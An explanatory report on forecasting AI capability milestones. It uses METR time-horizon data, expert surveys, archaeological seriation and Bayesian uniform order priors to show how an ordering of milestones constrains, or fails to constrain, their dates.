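# From an order of AI capability milestones to calibrated dates

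## Why knowing which milestone comes first does not say when

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do and by what date. Many forecasts concern milestones, which are stated capabilities with a test for whether an AI system has reached them, such as a given score on a given exam. Forecasters often agree on the order in which milestones will arrive but give dates that differ by decades. Archaeologists have worked on a similar problem since the nineteenth century, with finds that they can put in order but cannot date directly.

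### An order that fits two years or twenty

Take five milestones. The two easiest use a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit, which tests AI systems, explains the procedure. Its staff give a system more than a hundred software tasks, fit a curve of the chance of success against human working time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In order, the milestones are:

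1. Day-long tasks: a 50% time horizon of 8 hours.
2. Week-long tasks: a 50% time horizon of 40 hours.
3. Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
4. Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
5. Top-expert-dominating AI: AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

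The definition of Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", also defined the two milestones that follow Automated Coder.

AI systems have reached the day-long and week-long milestones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. METR published new measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

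Three milestones remain, and their order doesn't limit how long they will take. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's target is somewhat different, since its AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, rather than the best, at most non-physical work, and at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panel also answered half a year before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. Even so, people can agree on the order of the milestones while one expects the whole list to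 be complete in two years and another expects it to take twenty.

Part of their agreement follows from the definitions. An AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything also outdoes them at AI research, so it can hardly arrive before Superhuman AI Researcher. That order holds whether the gap between the two is a month or thirty years. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, identifies this gap as the crux of the disagreement. People with long timelines usually argue that an automated researcher would still have to wait for outside inputs, such as data from fields other than AI research. They can therefore accept every recent measurement of AI's contribution to AI research and still predict late dates.

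The five milestones form a total order, meaning that the order specifies which of any two comes first. A partial order leaves some pairs uncompared. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes another milestone, a robot that can walk into a random house and do the laundry. Adding this milestone to the list makes the order partial, because it could come before Automated Coder or after top-expert-dominating AI, and the definitions don't determine which.

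A milestone also depends on the test used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and suit a newcomer who knows little about the project. Work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Two forecasters who both write "week-long tasks" may therefore mean events years apart, so they should agree on the test before they argue about the date.

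### Hard for people, hard for AI, and late to arrive

People often confuse three ways of ordering tasks: by how hard they are for people, by how hard they are for AI systems, and by when AI systems first manage them.

Human difficulty is the easiest to observe but a poor guide to the other two. Second Thoughts points out that computers mastered chess and passed the bar exam sooner than many expected, while self-driving cars kept falling short of predictions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looks back at a survey of AI researchers on 32 milestones, notes that AI was writing high school essays while folding laundry and playing Angry Birds were still beyond it, though few people would call the essays the easiest of the three.

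The mismatch also appears within software work, where tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR sorts its tasks by how long they take human experts. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

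The scale in Fithian's result fails to be what statisticians call an interval scale, on which equal numerical steps stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. Places in a race do not form an interval scale, since the runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. An order of milestones, like places in a race, gives the sequence but not the time between them.

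Even if researchers knew exactly how hard every task is for current AI systems, AI could master the tasks in a different order, because progress depends on what developers train for and what they can afford. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one cause. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If two tasks are equally hard for current systems, AI will probably master the more easily checked one first. Cost can also delay a milestone. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, a system with all the required skills does not count until it is cheap enough to run.

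Capabilities reach the public in model releases, and one release can pass several milestones on the same day, even if they differ in difficulty. The recorded date is the date of a test. METR says testing usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, and it sometimes skips a model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no measured horizon.

### What turns an order into dates

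Turning an order of milestones into calibrated dates requires anchors, a rate of progress or a set of gap sizes, a model of how the rate may change, and a check against outcomes.

An anchor is an event in the order whose date forecasters know independently. The day-long milestone provides a fairly precise one. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on February 20, 2026, and the next models on Metavert's list, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had horizons of only 5.9 and 4.9 hours. The week-long milestone is harder to date because of saturation. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Metavert lists that model's horizon as 16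 hours or more. Nobody knows whether it could already do week-long tasks, so the anchor is only "no later than November 20, 2026".

A date also requires a rate of progress. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days over its whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. (With an earlier, smaller set of tasks, the figure since 2023 was 165 days.) Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update. If the horizon stood at 40 hours in November 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 50, or log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours.

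| Doubling time | Time from 40 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (whole record) | about 36 months | late 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | about 24 months | late 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | about 20 months | mid-2028 |

The choice of period moves the date by more than a year, even in the easier case where both milestones lie on the time-horizon scale. Automated Coder may not lie on that scale. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. To date the milestones after Automated Coder, a forecaster has to estimate the gaps some other way.

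All the dates in the table also assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after about 590 days rather than 740. If each takes 10% more, the wait is about 930 days. The gap widens for longer horizons. If doublings keep shortening by a tenth, infinitely many of them fit into 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon grows without limit in about three and a half years. If they keep lengthening by a tenth, the horizon continues to grow but is still finite at any date.

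Forecasters disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, largely because AI now takes part in AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Tadepalli thinks that growth in the computing power Anthropic spends on experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. If so, the acceleration depends partly on how fast a company can keep buying chips, and it is a mistake to extrapolate it as a self-feeding process. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

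With this much in doubt, a serious forecast is a spread of probabilities over dates. The spread before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the spread after accounting for it is the posterior. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues ran their existing model of AI progress, whose range of settings serves as the prior, and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between the two months was then slower than in most of the histories they had kept.

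A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the forecaster's assumptions. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The years from 2039 to 2065 are therefore a 50% credible interval. Whether to trust that interval depends on the forecaster's calibration, not on the interval's width. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, about half of a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals should contain the true value.

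Less than three months before the November estimates, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. One such miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, because events with a 4% chance happen one time in twenty-five, but a run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

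### Dating the past and dating the future

Archaeologists distinguish relative from absolute dating. Relative dating places finds before or after one another without giving years. In undisturbed ground a lower layer is older than the layer above it, and where graves share no layers, archaeologists can order them by the similarity of their contents, a technique called seriation. Absolute dating gives a range of calendar years. Radiocarbon dating, for instance, uses the steady decay of carbon-14 in once-living material. (Specialists call the conversion of a radiocarbon measurement into calendar years "calibration", which has nothing to do with the calibration of forecasts.)

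Since the 1990s many archaeologists have combined the order of the layers with radiocarbon measurements in statistical models, using the order as part of the prior and the measurements as the data. These models make explicit how much an order should narrow or shift a set of dates, which AI forecasters tend to judge by intuition. Other researchers have tested the models and published the errors they found, which show how such reasoning goes wrong.

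The comparison is seriously limited because archaeologists usually have dated evidence from both before and after an event, while AI forecasters only ever have dated milestones from before it. If a burial lies between a layer from about 1200 BC and a higher one from about 1150 BC, it dates from those fifty years even if it contains nothing datable. Without the upper layer, it could date from any time after about 1200 BC.

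Some archaeological models also assume that all sets of dates that respect the order within a fixed period are equally likely. A forecaster has to choose when that period ends, and the choice affects the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by then, and the headline year of 2050 is the date with even odds assuming that it does. If one person held both median answers, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date with even odds overall would be around 2057, by straight-line interpolation between the survey's figures for 2050 and 2065.

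Carbon-14 also decays at the same rate whatever anyone does, whereas the pace of AI progress depends on money, chips and political decisions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their 2027 forecast.

Forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against what happened, while an archaeologist may never learn the true year of a burial. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

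## Recovering an order from finds or test scores

### Petrie's graves

In the 1890s the archaeologist Flinders Petrie excavated about 2,000 graves at Naqada in Upper Egypt, dating from before the first pharaohs. According to World Archaeology's *Petrie at Naqada*, he selected 900 graves, about a quarter of those at Naqada and two other sites, and used their pottery to develop a new dating method. According to the Whipple Library in Cambridge, his students drew the pots, and he ordered the drawings by gradual changes in shape. Petrie called this sequence dating, and archaeologists now call it seriation.

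*A Theoretically-Sufficient and Computationally-Practical Technique for Deterministic Frequency Seriation* (Lipo, Madsen and Dunnell, 2015) explains that Petrie treated each grave as a sample from a continuous sequence in which types of pot replaced one another. Earlier archaeologists had treated a grave as a typical example of some period. Because a grave usually holds several types of pot, the combinations let Petrie order the pots and the graves at the same time.

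The order gave only relative dates, in part because a form may develop differently in different places, as The Past's *Flinders Petrie’s sequence dating chart* points out. Like many Victorian anthropologists, Petrie also assumed that forms develop from simple to complex. That assumption gives the sequence a direction, but potters can simplify a design as easily as elaborate it.

### From a table of finds to a sequence

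Presence-or-absence seriation works on a table with one row for each grave and one column for each pottery type. A 1 means that the grave contains the type and a 0 means that it doesn't. Here is an invented example, with the graves in the order of excavation:

| Grave | Type a | Type b | Type c | Type d | Type e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
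| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The archaeologist now moves the rows until the 1s in every column form one unbroken run. A type comes into use, stays in use for a while and disappears, so a gap in its column suggests that a grave is in the wrong place. Type b, for example, is in graves 1, 3 and 5, with gaps between them. This order removes all the gaps:

| Grave | Type a | Type b | Type c | Type d | Type e |
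|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s form a diagonal band, a sign that the ordering worked. Such a table has the consecutive-ones property. A computer can test for this property in time proportional to the size of the table, as *A Lex-BFS-based recognition algorithm for Robinsonian matrices* (2015) notes.

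Frequency seriation uses the share of each type, not just its presence. The American version goes back to Alfred Kroeber's 1916 study of potsherds near Zuni Pueblo. Kroeber's colleagues noticed that the share of a decorated type usually rises to one peak and then falls, so they looked for the order in which every type does this. If a type makes up 10%, 40% and 25% of the pottery in three successive assemblages (groups of objects found together), the order is acceptable. The order fails if the shares are 40%, 10% and 25%, because the type declines and then recovers. James Ford, who spread the method across the Americas, drew the shares as bars on strips of paper and rearranged the strips until the bars for each type formed the outline of a battleship.

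In 1951 George Brainerd and Eugene Robinson replaced the paper strips with arithmetic. They calculated the similarity of each pair of assemblages, put the results in a square table, and rearranged the rows and columns together until the numbers fell steadily with distance from the diagonal. Real data rarely fit this pattern perfectly. According to *Similarity-First Search* (2016), finding the closest table that does is NP-hard by one standard measure of closeness, which means that no known method stays fast as the table grows.

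### Where seriation goes wrong

The rule does not determine which end of the order comes first. In the example, 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 satisfies it just as well as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. *Active Seriation* (2026) states that, for similarity tables, the reverse of any valid order is also valid. Archaeologists need other evidence, usually layers in the ground, to tell which end is older.

Several quite different orders may also fit. If the excavators had never recorded type d, graves 1 and 5 would contain the same types and could change places. Grave 4 would have no type in common with the others and could go at either end. Counting reversals, eight orders would fit equally well. Noise makes the true order harder to recover, especially when each item resembles only its close neighbors. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) tested ordering methods on artificial data whose true order was known.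 With 300 items, short-range similarity and moderate noise, the methods' agreement with the true order was only between 0.25 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

Differences of place can look like differences of time, because two neighboring villages may decorate their pots differently in the same year. Differences of function can too, since a kitchen and a tomb need different pots. Ford therefore required assemblages to cover brief periods, belong to one cultural tradition and come from one local area. According to Lipo and colleagues, Robert Dunnell reexamined these conditions in 1970 and found that the periods only had to be of similar length. He also found that using a single local area was no real solution, since even a small area contains some variation. Dunnell proposed ordering the same sites several times with different materials, such as pottery, stone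 points and grave types, and trusting only the order common to all the materials.

Lipo and colleagues wrote a program that lists every order the data allow. Their Iterative Deterministic Seriation Solution (IDSS) starts with sets of three assemblages and discards any arrangement in which a type's share falls and then rises. It tries to add a fourth assemblage to either end of each surviving set, then a fifth, and stops when no set can grow. Any valid long order contains valid shorter ones, so the program can skip every extension of a failed set. To avoid mistaking chance differences in small samples for real ones, it randomly resamples each assemblage's contents many times and treats two shares as equal when their difference is within the resulting margin of error. The user also sets a limit on how much neighboring assemblages may differ.

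IDSS recovered the known order of 15 artificial assemblages in about 25 minutes. Checking all the possibilities for just 14 would take more than two years on a 64-core cluster. The researchers then ran the program on 20 assemblages of late prehistoric pottery from the Mississippi Valley, sorted into ten types. Archaeologists had used this kind of pottery to build the region's chronology, but the program returned 97 valid orders, none containing more than four of the 20 assemblages.

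The 97 short orders overlapped, so the researchers joined them into a branching network. Sites close together on the map tended to be neighbors in the network, and a resampling test gave moderate evidence that this wasn't chance (p = 0.04). Each branch may therefore reflect time, distance or both. Correspondence analysis, a standard statistical technique, had put the same 20 assemblages in a single line, but many types peaked more than once along it. A user who saw only that line could easily take it for a chronology.

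The single-peak rule is open to doubt. In Fraser Neiman's simulations, where people copied one another's styles at random, most styles rose and fell more than once. Madsen and Lipo (2016), in *Measuring Cultural Relatedness Using Multiple Seriation Ordering Algorithms*, therefore tried a rule that ignores peaks and places each assemblage next to the ones it most resembles. They simulated 32 communities that copied one another's styles for 12,000 time steps and split into two groups near the end. They drew samples of 500 artifacts per community from each of 50 runs, much as a field archaeologist would, and ordered a selection of the communities by both rules.

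The two rules gave identical networks in 80% of the runs, and in nearly all the others the networks differed in the position of one assemblage. For the Mississippi pottery, the networks were identical. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the single-peak rule, but weaker evidence that it is a chronology, because Madsen and Lipo compared the two sets of networks with each other and not with the true dates in the simulation. Both rules would lead to the same mistake if distance had shaped the pottery more than time.

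### The same table with AI models

Seriation can be applied to AI by replacing graves with models and pottery types with benchmarks. Nobody appears to have published a seriation of AI benchmarks, so the results below are invented. A 1 means the model scored above a fixed pass mark.

| Model | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
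| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Count the passes in each row and sort the models from fewest to most. Then count the passes in each column and sort the benchmarks from most to fewest:

| Model | R | P | T | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s now fill a triangle because capabilities mostly accumulate. A developer has little reason to give up a skill that its last model had. Pottery finds form a band instead, because styles go out of fashion and the lower left of the table empties. Psychologists call the triangle a Guttman scale. In a perfect one, you can work out from the number of passes exactly which benchmarks a model passed, so a model with three passes must have passed R, P and T. A looser version, invariant item ordering, also covers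 tests in which luck affects the results. As *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) defines it, if one question is harder than another for one test-taker, it is harder for all.

The archaeologists' rule would not have been enough to find this order, because sixteen orders of the five models give unbroken runs of 1s in every column. One of them is C, E, D, B, A, which puts the strongest model in the middle. The assumption that capabilities accumulate leaves only one of the sixteen and gives it a direction, from weaker to stronger.

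That direction reflects ability and not necessarily release order, since a company may release a small, cheap model after a large one. The order of the benchmarks is more useful to a forecaster. If the best available model never loses a skill, models first pass the benchmarks in the order R, P, T, Q, S, apart from ties.

Now add model F, which passes R, T and Q but fails P and S. Model E passes P and fails Q, while F does the opposite, so no arrangement restores the triangle. What happens next depends on the rule:

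| Rule | Where model F goes |
|---|---|
| Unbroken runs of 1s, as for graves | At the opposite end from A, past B and D |
| Rank by number of passes | Level with E |
| Change as few results as possible to restore the triangle | Level with B |
| Accept only exact triangles | Between C and B, not comparable with A or E |

F fits the rule for graves if P is treated as a style that had gone out of use by F's time, which makes sense for a pot but very little sense for a skill. Ranking by passes ties F with E and gets two of F's five results wrong. The next rule treats F's failure on P as a fluke and corrects only that cell. The strict rule works like IDSS and returns two overlapping sequences, C–A–E–B–D and C–F–B–D, which together form a partial order. Adding F also leaves benchmarks P and T with four passes each, so the number of passes no longer determines their order.

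F may be a specialist, trained heavily on whatever T and Q measure, which would make its odd row the AI version of a difference in function. The benchmark may also be faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses broken patterns of this kind to find faulty questions. For each pair of questions, it measures how well success on one predicts success on the other, under the constraint that doing better on one can never predict doing worse on the other. A question that relates weakly or negatively to most others may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. On questions from three AI benchmarks that reviewers had already checked, this measure was consistently among the best at ranking bad questions ahead of good ones. It comes from the same family of methods as the Guttman scale, but Hardy and colleagues use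 it to clean up tests, not to order milestones.

### How well one order fits real scores

Real pass-or-fail results can be far from a triangle. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice the underlying problem in a piece of professional work without being told to look for it. The best model passed 61 tasks and the runner-up, GPT-5.4, passed 47. In a perfect triangle, the best model would also have passed all 47, but it failed 21 of them. Those 21 tasks were mostly in organizational and strategic judgment, which looks more like specialization than luck, although *KWBench* notes that a single ability plus measurement noise could still produce such results.

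Scores on whole benchmarks average out much of the noise in single tasks, and they agree better. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Among benchmarks of the same category, such as mathematics or coding, it was 0.79, and across categories it was 0.68. (The method notes on the same page give 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, probably by mistake.)

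With so few models, a correlation of about 0.7 still allows real disagreement. If two benchmarks rank five models identically except that one model moves two places and two others shift by one, the correlation is exactly 0.7.

The figures probably also overstate how well one order fits the models that compete at any given time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The scores on METR's time-horizon tasks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and practically any test would put those two in the same order. Epoch AI expects tests to disagree more about the order of models released within a few months of one another.

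Rank correlations compare two benchmarks at a time. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analyzed all the benchmarks together using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, and the largest weights were of similar size, so it works as a measure of general capability. Epoch AI's index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score, relies on the same pattern.

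Burnham's next component had positive weights for tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights for understanding video and for research-level mathematics. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, is not among the heavily weighted tests, although people often describe the component as a split between coding and the other two. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so a colleague of Burnham's identified it as "Claude". The component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. He also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may strengthen whatever pattern is already dominant.

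Burnham describes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve everything at once. An order of milestones should last in the deep world, because it reflects difficulty, but a company in the contingent world can change the order by spending differently. Burnham considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

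Other studies disagree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an analysis that found a single general factor with one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. It attributes the conflict partly to collections of tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that the mismatch between human and AI difficulty also breaks any single scale that includes people.

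### A shared developmental order

Some AI researchers suspect that capabilities emerge in roughly the same order in every system, much as most children pass developmental milestones in a similar order. If so, forecasters could learn the order from past systems and see how far a new system has progressed through it.

The most direct test is in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026). The researchers used open models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The models' developers had saved copies at many points during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers tested about 20 copies of each model on 91 small tasks and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%. The tasks ranged from copying a string to multistep arithmetic, and 38 of them combined simpler ones, such as translating a word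 and then putting it in capitals.

The orders were similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models (range 0.64 to 0.93). Copying came early in every model, then simple changes such as capitalization, then grammatical forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Two models trained on very different data, one rich in code and the other mostly ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. This is evidence against the view that the order simply reflects each developer's choice of training data.

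Other results are less favorable. In 22 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its components, the combined task emerged before at least one component. The agreement between models also depended on how the pass mark was set. When Liu and colleagues recorded when a model reached half of its own best accuracy on a task, the mean correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed mark is better, because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task. Milestones normally use a fixed mark too. However, the study ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which makes the orders for two models that fail the same hard tasks look more similar.

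These models are also much smaller than the ones forecasters argue about, and the study covers only pretraining. Today's leading models acquire much of their skill as agents afterwards, through reinforcement learning on tasks their developers select. A common order in pretraining could persist through that stage, but developers have far more influence in it over which skills models learn first.

Even in pretraining, the order in which the models learned tasks was much more consistent than the timing. The amount of training text a model needed before it could do a given task differed from one model to the next.

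## What an order alone implies about dates

Bayesian chronological models combine the order of a site's layers with radiocarbon measurements, and they give dates even for layers that contain nothing to measure. They can also run without any measurements, in which case the dates follow only from the order and the chosen period. An order and a period are roughly all a forecaster has when starting from an ordered list of AI milestones.

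### Combining an order with measurements

For every possible set of dates, a model of this kind multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting the actual measurements if those were the true dates. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior. *Bayesian Analysis of Radiocarbon Dates* (Bronk Ramsey, 2009) places the order in the prior because excavators usually know it before the laboratory dates anything. Putting the order in the prior and the measurements in the likelihood is partly a convention, since both come from observing the same site and neither is inherently more reliable.

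*Bayesian radiocarbon modelling for beginners* (Buck and Juarez, 2024) sets out the simplest model, in which the prior is 1 for any set of dates in the right order and 0 for any other. Suppose the measurements make the 1190s, 1180s and 1170s BC equally likely for each of two layers. That gives nine combinations. If the lower layer formed in an earlier decade than the upper one, only three remain (lower layer first): 1190s and 1180s, 1190s and 1170s, 1180s and 1170s. The lower layer now has a two-thirds chance of dating from the 1190s and no chance of dating from the 1170s. With the same measurements, the order has made the lower layer's probable date earlier and the upper layer's later.

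Real sites have too many possible combinations of dates to list. Bronk Ramsey's example is 20 events that could each fall in any of a hundred five-year slots, which makes 10⁴⁰ combinations. Software therefore samples many of them, in proportion to their posterior probability, and summarizes the sample.

### Milestones between two anchors

To get dates from an order alone, the modeler has to choose a period and decide how likely each set of dates in that order is. The usual choice is the uniform order prior, which treats all these sets as equally likely. If the period runs from P to A and contains n events, the density is n!/(A−P)ⁿ for any set of dates in the right order and zero for any other. Without an order, each event could fall anywhere in the period and the density would be 1/(A−P)ⁿ. Only one of the n! possible orders is allowed, so the density for dates in that order is n! times as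 high. Guérin, Guitton-Boussion and colleagues (2026) know of no chronological modeling approach that uses a different prior for ordered dates (*The conflict between sampling resolution and stratigraphic constraints from a Bayesian perspective*).

You can simulate this prior by picking n random dates in the period and sorting them. The n + 1 gaps between them and the ends of the period all have the same average length, so the k-th event falls, on average, k/(n + 1) of the way through.

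Suppose three undated milestones lie between two anchors, one in January 2024 and the other in January 2026:

| Milestone | Mean date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | July 2024 | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Middle | January 2025 | April 2024 to September 2025 |
| Last | July 2025 | September 2024 to December 2025 |

The middle milestone arrives within the first fraction x of the period if at least two of the three random dates fall before x. The probability of this is 3x² − 2x³, which reaches 5% at x = 0.135 and 95% at x = 0.865, or about 3 and 21 months into the two years.

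The order doesn't narrow the dates much. The 90% interval for the middle milestone is about 17 months long, compared with 22 months for a milestone whose place in the order is unknown. Another anchor narrows them more. If the first milestone is dated to January 2025, the other two must fall within the remaining year, and their mean dates become May and September 2025.

A forecaster can also narrow the interval by listing more milestones, without learning anything about dates. If the middle milestone has four undated milestones on each side instead of one, its 90% interval shrinks to about 12 months, from July 2024 to June 2025. When Buck and Juarez added undated layers to a model of an imaginary site, the estimates for the dated samples likewise became more precise, and they doubted that a couple of extra layers carried that much information. AI milestones are more prone to this problem because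 a forecaster can turn one time-horizon milestone into five by choosing intermediate thresholds.

The meaning of "equally likely" also depends on the scale. BayLum, a program for luminescence dating, applies the uniform order prior to the logarithm of a sample's age instead of the age itself. For a single milestone due between 1 and 100 years from now, a prior that is uniform in years gives a median wait of about 50 years, while one that is uniform in the logarithm of years gives 10 years.

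### An open future

A forecaster has no later anchor, so they have to assume when the period ends. If they assume that AI will reach four ordered milestones, none reached yet, within ten years, the uniform order prior puts them at 2, 4, 6 and 8 years on average. With a forty-year horizon, the same milestones come at 8, 16, 24 and 32 years on average. Changing only the horizon moves the next milestone from two years away to eight.

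The same is true of the three milestones still open on the list at the start of this report. With a horizon of December 2036, the mean date is mid-2029 for Automated Coder and mid-2034 for top-expert-dominating AI. With the Forecasting Research Institute's cutoff of 2100, the means are 2045 and 2081.

The intervals don't correct for a badly chosen horizon, because they widen as the horizon lengthens. The 90% interval for the next of the four milestones runs from about seven weeks to just over five years with the ten-year horizon, and from six months to 21 years with the forty-year one.

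The problem gets worse as time passes without a milestone. Suppose AI reaches none of the four milestones in the first five of the ten years. Under the prior, all four must then fall in the remaining five years, so the expected wait for the next one drops from two years to one, even though most people would take the delay as a sign of slow progress.

Nicholls and Jones (1998), in *Radiocarbon dating with temporal order constraints*, explain that the uniform order prior is reasonable for a period within a longer process that was already running before P and continued after A. The period between two known AI milestones fits that description fairly well, with progress before, during and after it. The prior is a poor choice when P and A are only cautious outer limits, because the events tend to spread across the whole interval the modeler has allowed. A forecaster's horizon is usually such a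 limit.

### The hidden assumption about total span

A prior that makes every ordered set of dates equally likely doesn't make every span, the time from the first event to the last, equally likely. If n events occur in a period of R years and their span is s years, the first event can fall anywhere in the first R − s years, because the last must also fit within the period. Each of the n − 2 events in between can fall anywhere within the span. The probability density of the span is therefore proportional to (R − s)sⁿ⁻², and its mean is R(n − 1)/(n + 1).

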